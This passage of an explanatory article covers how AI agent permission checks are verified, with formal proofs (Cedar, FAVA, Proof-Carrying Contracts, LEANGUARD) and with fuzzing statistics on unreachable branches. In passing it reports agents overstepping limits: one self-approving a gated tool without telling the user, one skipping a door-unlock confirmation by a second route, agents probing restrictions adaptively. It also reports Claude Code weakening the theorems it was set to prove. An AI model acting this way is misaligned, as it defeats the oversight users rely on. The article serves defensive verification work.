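These figures come from one supervisor, one agent and a compiler for a simple language, so the exact ratios may not apply elsewhere. The general difference probably does, because changing proved code usually means changing the proof too. Permission checks change whenever a team adds a tool, so using a proved checker to test a new invariant for each version could take less work than repairing a full proof each time.

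### Proofs for 123 libraries

In October 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem applied such proofs to software that people already use. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs software on many generated inputs to find faults. Each OSS-Fuzz test has an entry point, a small program that passes an input to the library.

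EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 fuzz-test entry points and every input smaller than 64 megabytes. For each such input, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so no one could test them all.

A failed assertion stops the program. If a programmer puts a failing assertion in a branch that supposedly never runs, a proof that the program cannot crash shows that no input covered by the proof reaches that branch. Branch 4 of the file-tool check contains no assertion. It allows the call and the program continues normally, so a no-crash proof would succeed even though renames were getting through.

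*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) gives the total length of the proofs in its title. OpenNET's Russian news report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) gives a figure of about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that the generated tests had missed, and prepared fixes for them. One bug, in the XML-reading library libexpat, was a buffer overflow, an error that writes past the end of a block of memory. Some of the proofs therefore apply to a repaired library, not the version people had been running.

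The proofs leave out a good deal:

- inputs of 64 megabytes or more
- parts of a library that the entry points never use
- programs that do several things at once in separate threads
- wrong results that don't cause a crash, except where an assertion tests for them
- any difference between real computers and the models of Linux and the RISC-V processor that the proofs use

A week later, the security company Zellic and its partner V12 published a proof for x86. Most desktop computers and servers have x86 processors, which are harder to model than RISC-V. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes the proof as covering a complete Linux program, including the standard C library built into it.

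In November, Google DeepMind went beyond crashes and proved security properties of the messaging app Signal. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports 6.5 million lines of proof about the machine code of Signal's main library. The proofs depend on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which specify what the code should do and how the processor behaves. That is a lot to get right, since Axon's processor model and instruction printer contained at least five errors in about 1,100 lines.

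Developers have also begun to use these methods on agent scaffolds. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had a Claude model translate the Claude Agent SDK into Lean, which led to 16 sets of fixes for bugs and timing errors. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) welcomes the result but adds that a checked proof verifies only its own model and specification. Tolmach and Klaus both work for a company that sells verification services, but Axon's faulty processor model supports their point. If the same language model writes both the proof and the list of operations that a tool offers, any operation missing from the list will also be missing from the proof. A person or a program therefore has to check the list against the tool's actual definition.

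## Proofs about the permission rules of agents

Nobody can yet prove which tool calls a language model will make, because its choices depend on whatever text it has read. Proving properties of the permission check is much easier, because the check is usually ordinary deterministic code and the model can influence it only through the calls it requests. A proof about the check therefore holds for any model, including one that a malicious web page has misled.

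Michael and Roesner, in their review of 21 permission systems, argue for proving that the code enforcing permissions is correct. They accept that such proofs are difficult, but enforcement code is a small part of an agent, and proving it correct can give strong guarantees about a system even if its other components are untrusted. They add that agents greatly widen the range of events this code may face, so its behaviour on unforeseen inputs matters more. Eleven of the systems define their policies formally, for example in a typed language or a temporal logic, but none has enforcement code that has been proved correct. Two of them, *f*-secure and FORGE, have formal analyses of their designs but unverified implementations.

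Proofs about permission rules need a fixed check, and some products don't have one. Michael and Roesner also tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. In the Claude chatbot, they set a tool to "Needs approval" and found that a model sometimes approved use of the tool without telling the user. In one case, it approved creating an email draft.

The check also includes the code that parses the request, loads the rules and works out where a path leads, even though the decision itself may take only a few lines. Several of the flaws in Claude Code were in code of this kind.

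### Five properties of a permission check

*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) proposes five properties for a system that checks each tool call before it runs. In this design, every agent has a "passport", a signed credential that lists the kinds of action it may take and limits such as a maximum payment.

| Property | Requirement | Can a proof about the check alone establish it? |
|---|---|---|
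| Determinism | The same inputs always give the same decision | Yes |
| Completeness | Every valid input gets a decision | Yes |
| Fail-closed | The check refuses if the passport is invalid or the policy is unavailable | Yes |
| Non-bypassability | No tool call runs without approval | No, because the scaffold has to call the check |
| Auditability | Every decision produces a signed record | Partly, because other code has to store the record |

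Uchibeke calls his non-bypassability result a proposition that depends on trusting the platform, because nothing in the algorithm can force a scaffold to run it. The OpenClaude flaw, where an early approval skipped the folder check, shows how that trust can fail.

Completeness and failing closed matter most for branches that programmers believe are impossible, but neither would have caught branch 4 of the file-tool example. The check in that example is complete because it returns a decision, "allow", even for a rename request. Uchibeke's fail-closed property covers bad passports and missing policies, but not unfamiliar requests.

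A separate step in his algorithm refuses any kind of action that the passport does not list, which handles most unfamiliar requests. The algorithm then compares the call with a set of rules, each of which can only refuse it. If no rule refuses the call and the passport doesn't require a person's approval, the last line allows it. That line is a catch-all like branch 4, but much narrower. If the colleague who added rename had classed it as a kind of write, and no rule looked at the file's destination, the algorithm would have allowed the rename.

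The word "valid" in the completeness property also needs attention, because the published algorithm has no line for malformed calls, although the running program refuses them. Uchibeke's company, APort, ran a public contest in which people tried to persuade an AI banking agent to make unauthorised transfers. The check refused 173 calls because they were malformed, for example because a required field was missing. The algorithm also includes asking a person for approval, which the reference program does not yet do. A proof about the algorithm therefore covers a slightly different check from the one people use.

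In the contest, 74.6% of attempts succeeded under a permissive policy, and none of 879 succeeded under the strictest one. The fixed code blocked attempts even when people had persuaded the model. But Uchibeke describes the strictest policy as granting no capabilities and setting a limit of zero dollars, so a program that refused everything would have produced the same result.

### FAVA: turning a policy into a graph

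Many rules concern a sequence of actions, such as never sending secret data over the network. *FAVA* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses a solver to check such rules before each action that has an effect.

A language model first reads the task and extracts its purpose, the data to protect, the proposed actions, any required steps, and the places where data may end up. Ordinary code then turns this into a graph. Each node is a data source, a tool call or a destination, and each edge shows that one node depends on another. Nodes carry labels such as "secret", which spread along the edges.

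Suppose an agent reads a file of passwords, summarises it, and tries to send the summary to a website. The "secret" label passes from the file to the summary and then to the sending step. FAVA removes a label only if the data pass through a function that the policy allows to remove it, such as one that redacts secrets, and summarising does not count as redaction.

To write the rule as a formula, let *H(v)* be true if step *v* carries secret data, and let *A(v)* be true if the system permits step *v* to send data over the network. The policy requires, for every step *v*:

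not (*H(v)* and *A(v)*)

The solver looks for a set of permissions that gives the proposed action everything it needs and breaks no rule. Here the label makes *H* true for the sending step, which also needs *A* to be true, so no solution exists. FAVA blocks the action and reports the path the secret took. Rules about order work similarly. To require tests before a commit, the policy makes permission to commit imply that an earlier step recorded the tests as passed.

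FAVA permits an action when its solver finds a solution, whereas a programmer who uses a solver to look for a call that reaches branch 4 hopes that none exists. Contradictory constraints therefore make FAVA refuse the action, but they would give the programmer a vacuous proof that the branch is unreachable. A missing label or rule is more dangerous in FAVA because it makes a solution easier to find, which could permit an action that should be refused. FAVA also blocks an action with no detected violation if the extracted information marks the task as sensitive, dangerous or ambiguous.

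The soundness theorem states that, for a finite graph and a fixed translation of the policy, any permissions the solver grants obey every rule in that translation. Zhang and colleagues exclude the earlier step in which the language model reads the task, so the theorem does not cover labels that the model misses. They also assume that every relevant action passes through FAVA's gateway and that tools never exceed the permissions granted. The prototype treats a shell command as a single coarse action, and it does not model simultaneous tool calls or changes that occur between checking a permission and using it.

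Zhang and colleagues tested FAVA on 801 cases. It made the right decision in 90.5% of them, blocking 98.9% of the violations and allowing 57.7% of the harmless actions. The totals hide a large difference between the four test sets, which is clearer next to the score that a program would get by refusing everything:

| Test set | Violations blocked | Harmless actions allowed | FAVA's score | Score for refusing everything |
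|---|---|---|---|---|
| OctoBench | 196 of 201 | 1 of 16 | 90.8% | 92.6% |
| OpenAgentSafety | 301 of 303 | 2 of 56 | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| ActPlane, public cases | 20 of 20 | 15 of 15 | 100% | 57.1% |
| ActPlane, recorded traces | 114 of 114 | 76 of 76 | 100% | 60.0% |

On the first two sets, where FAVA had to interpret ordinary written instructions, it allowed only 3 of 72 harmless actions and did no better than refusing every action. It made no mistakes on the recorded traces, but there the benchmark supplied the evidence of what had happened.

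Zhang and colleagues blame the extraction step for the errors. In one case, FAVA blocked an apology because it quoted an offensive phrase the user had supplied. In another, the language model missed a project's testing rules, so the solver had no constraint to apply. The solver typically took less than a millisecond.

### Proof-Carrying Contracts: a proof for every call

Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, have people write a contract stating which conditions must always remain true, instead of the usual rules that decide which calls are safe. The agent has to prove that each call keeps those conditions true. A program called the Airlock checks the proof and runs the call only if the proof is correct.

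In the example, a travel agent has a budget of 2,000 euros, may send the customer's passport only to the consulate, and may book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. If the agent has already committed 900 euros and tries to book a room for 1,000, it can prove that the total stays within budget. With a room for 1,200 euros, the total would exceed the budget, so no such proof exists.

The statement to prove depends on a model of the tool. Let *C(s)* mean that state *s* satisfies the contract, and let *D(i, s, s′)* mean that a call with input *i*, starting in state *s*, might pass through state *s′*. The agent must prove two things about every active state *s* that satisfies the contract and fits what the agent can see:

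- At least one state *s′* satisfies *D(i, s, s′)*.
- Every state *s′* that satisfies *D(i, s, s′)* also satisfies *C(s′)*.

The second condition is the safety requirement, and the first prevents a vacuous proof. Without it, a call with no possible outcomes listed in the model would trivially satisfy the contract, and the agent could run it even though nobody had modelled it.

The guarantee holds only if the tool model covers every state the real call can reach, including partial results, errors, timeouts and intermediate states. The model must also cover outside changes, such as a price rising while the call runs. It may over-approximate by including states that never occur, though these can make proofs harder to find.

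The situation may change while the agent prepares a proof. The agent therefore has to prove that the call would still be safe after a stated number of the Airlock's own control steps, after which the permission expires. This addresses the time-of-check to time-of-use problem, which FAVA leaves out.

The Airlock writes the statement to be proved, so an agent cannot weaken the theorem to make its work easier. Claude Code often did this while building the Axon compiler. The call does not run without an accepted proof. If the call is blocked, the agent receives the reason and can correct the proof or choose another action. Meanwhile, the Airlock keeps the contract in force by itself, and can end it at a deadline and refund the customer.

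With this design, the file tool would not need branch 4, because a call that nobody has considered has no proof and does not run. But a safe call also fails if the agent can't find its proof in time.

How often that would happen is unknown. Ciliberto and colleagues checked their theory in Lean, but they report no benchmark results and leave practical evaluation to later work. They recommend reporting completed tasks alongside violations and rejected calls, so that a system can't score well by rejecting everything. FAVA's results on OctoBench show why completed tasks should be reported.

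### Cedar: a proved model and a tested program

Cedar, an access-rule language developed by Amazon Web Services (AWS), is already used commercially for agents. A Cedar policy either permits or forbids certain requests. Cedar allows a request only if at least one "permit" policy applies and no "forbid" policy does.

If the file tool's rules were written in Cedar, they would permit reads, as well as writes inside the project. No policy would permit a rename, so Cedar would refuse it. This protection depends on the policies naming specific actions. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) gives an example policy for a to-do list application that lets the owner of a list perform any action on it. A policy that broad would automatically cover any new operation.

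Disselkoen and colleagues modeled Cedar in Lean and proved seven properties of the model. Four concern the decision: a matching "forbid" policy always overrides any "permit", Cedar refuses by default, every approval comes from some "permit" policy, and the order of the policies makes no difference. The other three are that Cedar can safely skip policies irrelevant to a request, that policies its validator accepts never cause type errors, and that its functions always finish.

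The property about type errors concerns a branch that policy authors could easily overlook. If a policy causes an error while Cedar evaluates it, for example by referring to a detail that the request lacks, Cedar ignores that policy. This can let a request through if the ignored policy is a "forbid", whereas ignoring a "permit" can only lead to a refusal. The validator checks policies in advance against a schema, which describes the actions and data that requests may contain. The proof shows that policies that pass this check cannot cause such errors, provided that requests match the schema.

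The proofs cover 1,673 lines of Lean, but the program that customers run is 15,693 lines of Rust. To check whether the two versions agree, Disselkoen and colleagues generate millions of random policies and requests, run them through both, and look for different answers. They run each test for six hours a day. They also test some properties directly on parts of the Rust program that have no Lean model, such as the code that reads policies.

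The proofs revealed four bugs, and the random tests revealed 21 more. One of the four made the validator run forever on an input that the random tests were extremely unlikely to generate, so they had missed it. The tests also missed a mistake in how the Rust program evaluated "in", the operation that decides, for example, whether a user belongs to a group. The theorems about the Lean model were true, but they could not guarantee correct answers from the Rust program, which handled group membership differently.

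In 2024, Disselkoen and colleagues judged that tools for proving properties of Rust code directly were not yet good enough. The proofs about compiled libraries in late 2026 suggest that this obstacle is shrinking. *LEANGUARD* (2026), which appeared several months after Michael and Roesner finished their review, does not need a second version of the rules. Its rules for agents are Lean definitions that the running system executes directly, so the theorems are about the code that runs. Lean checks the proofs when somebody builds the policy, so the checking does not delay tool calls.

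#### Cedar in front of an agent's tools

According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), customers have been able to use Cedar for agents since March 2026. A gateway between the agent and its tools checks each request and blocks any that no policy permits. Customers can write policies in Cedar or describe them in ordinary language for a model to translate.

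AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains how automated analysis then checks the translation. The analysis turns policies into formulas and looks for conditions that can never be true or are always true, much like a search for unreachable branches in a program. In one example, the policy writer meant to permit refunds only for customers whose tier is gold or platinum, but wrote "and" instead of "or", so the policy can never apply.

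The analysis also compares versions of a policy. In another example, a policy allows bulk discounts except on limited-edition products, and somebody narrows the exception to orders of more than 200 items. The analysis reports the new version as more permissive, because it allows a discount on an order of 73 limited-edition items that the old version denied. The edit looks like an extra restriction because it adds a condition. A comparison of this kind would not have caught the rename, because nobody edited the file tool's rules.

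Cedar does not keep a record of earlier requests, and *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) notes that this limits the rules it can express about the order of an agent's actions. Zhang and colleagues found ordering rules in 90% of the agent projects they examined on GitHub. LEANGUARD's rules can refer to earlier events, so a rule can allow an agent to write to a file only after reading it.

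### Where the proved policy ends

Two flaws from 2026 were in software that connects Cedar to other programs. OSV's *CVE-2026-55772* (2026) concerns CedarJava, which passes requests from Java programs to the Rust engine. In some circumstances the engine could mistake a plain record of data for an entity, Cedar's term for something with an identity, such as a user or a file. The connecting code could thus change the meaning of a request, which could make the engine's decision wrong. The developers fixed the flaw in versions 2.3.6, 3.4.1 and 4.9.0.

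OSV's *CVE-2026-49473* (2026) describes a flaw in a component that applies Cedar to Express web applications. It classes the flaw as an interpretation conflict that led to incorrect authorization. The entry advises developers not to rely on the component alone if actions on overlapping web paths have different permission levels.

A correct engine can also enforce the wrong policy. *AutoCedar* (2026) measured how often a language model's Cedar policies match the intended ones. Of 200 policies the model wrote directly, 66.0% were equivalent to the reference policy. The share rose to 89.0% when a verifier returned errors and counterexamples that the model used to correct its policies. The seven theorems would still hold for the remaining 11%, since they guarantee only that Cedar applies whatever policy it is given.

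All of these systems also rely on a description of what each tool does. Suppose the file tool's write operation starts saving a copy of the old file to a shared backup folder outside the project, and nobody updates the tool's description. Cedar would allow the operation as a write inside the project. FAVA's graph would have no edge to the backup folder, and the Airlock would accept a proof that considered only the project's files. Each theorem would still be true even though a copy of the old file had left the project.

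AWS generates the schema for its policies from the tools' descriptions, so administrators don't have to keep a separate list of operations. Cedar catches renamed or missing inputs when it validates the policies. But the schema omits any effect that a tool's description omits. AWS also says that the gateway intercepts the actions that pass through it, so the policy doesn't cover tools that the agent can reach by another route.

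Ciliberto and colleagues handle such assumptions by recording who is responsible for each one. For example, a payment company might commit to accepting instructions only from the Airlock and provide evidence that it does. The record doesn't make the assumption true, but it makes a broken assumption easier to trace and shows which proofs need review if the company changes its access rules.

Describing a tool too broadly is safer than leaving out one of its effects, but for coding agents even an accurate description can be too broad to be useful. The description of a shell tool has to include almost any change to the files the tool can reach, so an agent could prove very few commands safe.

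Proofs of this kind therefore suit narrow tools, such as one that issues refunds, better than a general-purpose shell. A sandbox can help by limiting what the shell can change, so the proof's model can leave out everything beyond those limits. The model must still include whatever the sandbox permits, such as creating symbolic links.

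## What fuzzing can show about a branch that no test has reached

A proof about a tool depends on a description of what the tool does. Fuzzing doesn't need one, because it runs the real program on many generated inputs and records what happens. Any input that triggers a supposedly unreachable branch proves that the branch is reachable. If no input triggers it, the tests are still evidence that the branch is unreachable, and statistical methods can estimate how strong that evidence is, but only if the generated inputs resemble those that occur in use.

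Fuzzing is practical on a very large scale. *Reachable Coverage* (Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) reports that OSS-Fuzz found about 41,000 bugs in more than 650 open-source projects in its first five years.

### How a coverage-guided fuzzer searches

The simplest fuzzers generate inputs at random and learn nothing from the results. A coverage-guided fuzzer also records which parts of the program each input runs, known as its coverage. *Learning Inputs in Greybox Fuzzing* (2018) describes the usual loop:

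1. Run the program on a starting input, called a seed.
2. Change the seed slightly, for example by flipping a few bits, and run the program again.
3. If the new input follows a path that no earlier input followed, add it to the set of seeds. Otherwise discard it.
4. Pick a seed from the set and return to step 2.

Step 3 lets the fuzzer build on partial success, but narrow conditions can still stop it. *Rare-Seed Generation for Fuzzing* (Saha, Sarker and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a program that does most of its work only if a text starts with the letters DOC and has the letters ATT a little further on. A one-byte character has 256 possible values, so random text starts with DOC about once in 17 million tries, and has both DOC and ATT in the right places about once in 280 trillion.

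A coverage-guided fuzzer does much better because this program compares one character at a time. A text beginning with D takes a new path, so the fuzzer keeps it and can then look for the O. If every change affected only the next character needed, the fuzzer would find all six letters in about 1,500 tries. In practice, it changes characters at random positions and often overwrites letters that were already right. Saha and colleagues ran AFL, a widely used fuzzer, on the program five times for an hour each, and four of the runs never produced both sets of letters.

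An agent scaffold often compares the whole name of an operation in one step, which gives a fuzzer even less feedback. An input containing "renamf" takes the same path as one containing "xxxxxx", so the fuzzer doesn't save it as progress toward "rename". Random six-letter strings would match "rename" about once in 309 million tries.

### Directing tests towards rare branches

A solver can calculate the input that a narrow condition requires. Concolic execution, for example, runs the program on a real input, records the conditions along the way as formulas, and uses the solver to find an input that would make the program take a different branch. Some fuzzers switch to a solver when they stop making progress, but it can take a long time to become clear that they have stopped.

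Saha and colleagues look for the difficult paths before fuzzing starts. Their method estimates what share of possible values would satisfy each condition, combines these shares along each path, and picks the least likely paths. Concolic execution then produces inputs that follow those paths, and the fuzzer uses them as seeds. When AFL started from the seed DOC, it found both sets of letters within 40 minutes on average. When it started from a seed that followed a rarer path and already contained both sets, it reached the deeper code immediately. Such seeds also improved the coverage of three other fuzzers on programs with many narrow conditions.

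*Learning Inputs in Greybox Fuzzing* uses earlier runs of the program to choose new inputs that are likely to reverse a particular condition.

Saha and colleagues point out that ordinary fuzzing, which changes inputs at random, makes it hard to tell a path that no input can follow from one that is merely rare. A solver can help. If it finds an input for the path, developers can run that input to check. If it proves that no such input exists, the result still depends on the proof's assumptions. If it runs out of time, developers know no more than before.

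### What a hit proves

When a fuzzer reaches the branch, that proves the branch is reachable in actual use only if the same input and state could occur there. Generated inputs are passed to the code under test by a small program called the harness. A harness that tests the permission check alone can supply inputs that the full scaffold would discard, so developers should run the same input through the full scaffold before concluding that users could reach the branch.

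An unrealistic harness can also keep a fuzzer from reaching branches. *Reachable Coverage* treats the harness and the seeds as parts of the fuzzer because they help determine which code it can reach. For example, a harness that always starts with a valid settings file will never run the code that handles a damaged one, however long the fuzzer runs.

A fuzzer can reach branch 4 of the file-tool check without anyone noticing, because fuzzers usually detect crashes and memory errors, and the branch causes neither. So developers need to put a failing assertion in the branch or check the coverage record for that line.

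### What a million misses prove

As with repeated attempts on a sandbox, if each test independently reaches the branch with probability *p*, the chance that *n* tests all miss is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the largest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with *n* misses, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so:

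*p* ≈ 3/*n*

This is the 95% upper bound on *p*. If the true probability were any higher, there would have been a more than 95% chance that at least one of the *n* tests reached the branch.

If a million fuzzed inputs all miss the branch, the 95% upper bound on the chance that an input reaches it is 3 in a million. A popular agent may handle ten million tool calls, and at that rate about 30 of them would reach the branch.

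| Tests without a hit | Upper bound per call | Hits this allows in ten million calls |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 30 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 |
| 1 billion | 3 in a billion | 0.03 |

Even after 30 million tests that miss the branch, it could still run once in ten million calls. If developers expect ten million calls in use and want at most a 5% chance that any of them reaches the branch, they need about 580 million tests without a hit, or roughly 58 for every call. The branch may well be unreachable, but no number of misses can lower the bound on its hit rate to zero, and the tests would look the same if it ran once in a trillion calls.

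The same calculation applies to a record of trouble-free use. NATS processed 15 million flight plans without a delay, which gives an upper bound of one failure in five million plans, or about one every 20 months at the system's usual volume.

### Behaviours seen only once

The 3/*n* bound concerns one branch that somebody has already picked out. Developers may also want to know how likely the next input is to do anything that testing has not yet seen. This is the residual risk, and they can estimate it from the number of behaviours that occurred exactly once, written *f*₁:

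residual risk ≈ *f*₁ / *n*

If 12 behaviours each appeared exactly once in a million tests, the estimated chance that the next test shows a new behaviour is 12 in a million. At that rate, about 120 of every ten million similar calls in use would behave in a way no test had shown.

This works because each input in the record can be treated as if it were new and compared with all the others. Of the million inputs, 12 showed behaviour that none of the others did, so it is reasonable to expect about 12 in a million further inputs to show new behaviour as well.

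The formula is called the Good–Turing estimate. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* attributes the invention of such estimators to Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good, and connects them with the two men's work on the German navy's Enigma cipher. Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many species a survey has missed. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied it to fuzzing by treating each input as an animal and each path through the program as a species.

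Böhme ran AFL for a week on libjpeg-turbo, a library that reads images. He recorded these figures on the first day:

| Time | Inputs | Paths seen once | Residual risk | Average inputs needed for a new path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 63.6 million | 447 | 7 in a million | 142,000 |
| 24 hours | 124.8 million | 95 | 0.8 in a million | 1.3 million |

Without the estimate, an engineer would have seen only that the last new path appeared 18 minutes before the 12-hour mark and 31 seconds before the 24-hour mark. Those times suggest that new paths were becoming more common, when they had become about nine times rarer. AFL found no crashes all week.

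The estimate is less accurate when one input can reach many new parts of a program at once. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, describe an imaginary program in which the 100th input is the first to enter a long, rarely used section. The number of code blocks seen exactly once jumps from 4 to 1,021, and the formula gives an impossible probability of 10.21. Lee and Böhme instead count the inputs that reach at least one such block. Only three of the 100 inputs do, so the estimate is 3%.

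They compared the two methods on eight real programs, using a fuzzer with its coverage guidance switched off. To find the true rate at any point, they ran as many more inputs as they had already run and counted how many reached new code. The Good–Turing estimate was off by 0.7 to 16 times the true rate on average, depending on the program, and the new method by 0.1 to 5 times. Good–Turing usually overestimated the risk, which wastes testing time but is safer than underestimating it when someone is deciding whether to trust a branch.

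### When the tests do not resemble use

Suppose the developer who wrote the file-tool check fuzzes the whole scaffold with a generator that picks "read" or "write" at random and invents a path. After a million tests, branches 1, 2 and 3 have each run many thousands of times, but branch 4 has never run. The upper bound on the probability that a test reaches branch 4 is 3 in a million. If each branch counts as one behaviour, none has occurred exactly once, so the estimated residual risk is zero.

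Once the tool offers rename, neither figure applies. If 5% of real calls are renames, branch 4 runs 500,000 times in ten million calls. The arithmetic was right, but the generator never produced a rename, so the tests gave no information about what renames do. Böhme likewise warns that statistics from AFL hold only for inputs that it can generate from its seeds.

A simple inequality shows when a bound from testing applies to actual use. Suppose that every possible input makes up a share of real calls at most *k* times as large as its share of the tests. Then:

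chance of reaching the branch in use ≤ *k* × chance of reaching it in a test

If *k* is 1, inputs occur in the same proportions in use as in the tests, and the bound applies unchanged. If *k* is 100, some inputs are 100 times as common in use, and a million test runs that all miss the branch give a bound of 3 in 10,000, or 3,000 hits in ten million calls. If an input can occur in use but never in the tests, no value of *k* is large enough, and the tests give no bound.

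The author can fix the generator by making it choose operations from the scaffold's own list, which should also supply the assumption for a proof. With three operations, about a third of the tests would be renames, and branch 4 would almost certainly run within the first few dozen tests. The generator should also produce requests that are malformed or missing fields, since a model can produce those too.

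Adaptive input sources cause a different problem, because the formulas assume that the probability stays the same from one input to the next. Coverage-guided fuzzers break this assumption, since each new seed changes what they try next. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, call the effect adaptive bias and note that the chance of finding a particular error rises as the fuzzer runs. Lee and Böhme add that the ordinary Good–Turing estimate is then too low, so it understates the remaining risk. Researchers have developed corrected formulas for guided fuzzers.

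No such correction is available for an attacker who adapts, or for an agent that keeps looking for another way after a refusal. An attacker may send only the input that makes up one in a billion tests, in which case *k* is a billion. If somebody might want to reach a branch, the 3/*n* bound therefore covers only the chance of reaching it by accident. OpenAI's agents behaved more like an adaptive attacker than a random generator when they shared discoveries through the package service.

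### Estimating how much code is reachable

If developers knew how much of a program their fuzzer could ever reach, they could tell when it had reached everything, and a branch that had still not run would look much more likely to be unreachable. Several statistical estimators try to predict this total. One that Böhme used adds a correction to the number of paths already found, based on how many occurred once (*f*₁) and twice (*f*₂):

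estimated total ≈ paths found + *f*₁² / (2*f*₂)

After 12 hours on libjpeg-turbo, AFL had found 4,944 paths. Of these, 447 had occurred once and 70 twice, which gave an estimated total of about 6,370 paths. By the end of the week, AFL had found 5,392 paths, and the estimate had fallen to 5,408.

Researchers have trouble checking estimates of the maximum coverage a fuzzer can achieve because nobody knows how much of a large program is reachable. Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing*, propose building programs whose reachable code is known. They start with a randomly generated grammar, a set of rules for forming sentences in an artificial language. From each grammar they generate a parser, a program that reads such sentences, with one procedure for each named part of the grammar. They create code that they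 know is unreachable by adding parts that no other rule leads to.

The 2025 paper is a registered report, which sets out a method for testing 12 estimators before the researchers have any results, so it does not measure how far the estimators err. The researchers plan to generate 100 parsers, averaging 100,000 lines each, and to fuzz every one 100 times for at least 24 hours. They will then compare the estimates with the known totals and check whether the estimators' 90% confidence intervals contain those totals. A second test, on 32 real programs, will group the results into intervals of different lengths, such as 15 or 60 minutes, which should make little difference to a reliable estimator.

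The earlier study, *Reachable Coverage*, measured the errors of seven estimators. It first used five small programs of 173 to 570 lines, running the fuzzer until ten times as many tests found nothing new. Errors were large at first, but six of the seven estimators then came within 15% of the correct total on average, always overestimating it.

The estimators did much worse on six real programs. The table gives the number of code blocks that the fuzzer had covered after a day, the range of totals that the seven estimators predicted at that point, and the number covered after a week:

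| Program | Covered after a day | Predicted total | Covered after a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| ffmpeg | 15,296 | 15,362–17,237 | 22,555 |
| freetype2 | 6,294 | 6,439–7,068 | 7,204 |
| gif2png | 486 | 486 | 506 |
| jasper | 3,959 | 4,004–4,517 | 4,584 |
| jsoncpp | 1,113 | 1,113 | 1,124 |
| readelf | 2,716 | 2,782–3,105 | 3,056 |

For five of the six programs, the fuzzer covered more in a week than any estimator had predicted. The most worrying cases are gif2png and jsoncpp, where all seven estimators indicated after a day that the fuzzer had nothing left to find. The fuzzer reached another 20 blocks in gif2png by the end of the week, so a developer who had taken the estimate as evidence that those blocks were unreachable would have been wrong.

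Waiting for coverage to level off doesn't solve the problem. The same study examined week-long runs of 11 fuzzers on 32 programs and found a clear limit to coverage for only one. For most of the others, each tenfold increase in running time added about the same amount of coverage.

Analysing the code without running it didn't give a dependable total either. For ffmpeg, one such tool counted 8,850 reachable blocks, but the fuzzer ran well over twice as many, so the tool had left out some reachable code.

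Later work has not settled how to correct the estimators. *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to test a proposed rule that the estimate should be trusted only when as many code elements have run exactly once as exactly twice, because coverage guidance should by then have little influence left. Researchers also disagree about whether estimates are usually too high or too low. The 2023 study found estimates for real programs too low, while a separate study of seven programs by Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026) describes existing estimators as often too high.

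Even a perfect estimate would give only the number of reachable blocks. A developer who learned that three more were reachable would still not know whether branch 4 was one of them.

### Fuzzing the written rules of agent skills

Some of an agent's restrictions are written in ordinary language and not enforced by code. A skill is a package of instructions, sometimes with scripts, for a task such as managing email. Its instructions may include guardrails, safety rules such as "ask the user before deleting anything". *No Attack Required* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) introduces SEFZ, a fuzzer that tests whether agents break these rules when nobody is trying to make them.

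For each guardrail, a language model fills in a short form that records the restricted action and what must happen before it, usually a confirmation. Ordinary code turns the form into a forbidden pattern, such as a user's request followed by a deletion with no confirmation in between. SEFZ then writes requests that a legitimate user might make, runs the agent on them in a sandbox with simulated side effects, and records every tool call.

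Like a coverage-guided fuzzer, SEFZ builds on partial success. A run scores 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, depending on how much of the forbidden pattern appeared. For example, if an agent reaches the restricted action but asks for confirmation first, the run scores 2/3. SEFZ favours the kinds of change to a request that have scored well so far.

Li and colleagues collected all 13,433 skills in the public marketplace for OpenClaw, an open-source agent program. They kept 402 that stated explicit safety rules, handled sensitive data and could change something. SEFZ found violations in 120 of them (29.9%), in an average of 11 minutes per skill. The rate applies only to this selected group, not the whole marketplace.

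One skill for controlling a smart home required the agent to confirm with the user before unlocking a door. The skill's script was written for a person at a terminal and asked for confirmation there. An agent has no such terminal, so the script could not read an answer, and its fallback treated the failure as consent. The skill also offered a second, general way to operate devices that skipped the confirmation, and the agent used that one. The marketplace classed the report as urgent and temporarily hid the skill. Li and colleagues recommend that skill authors state separately how each rule applies when a person, an automated script or an agent runs the skill.

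#### How SEFZ reaches a verdict

SEFZ ran each request three times and combined the records. Ordinary code then searched the combined record for the forbidden pattern, so the same record always gives the same result. However, a language model helped label the events in the record, for example as a deletion or a confirmation, and a wrong label can produce a wrong result. The combined record could also, in principle, contain a sequence of events that did not happen in any single run.

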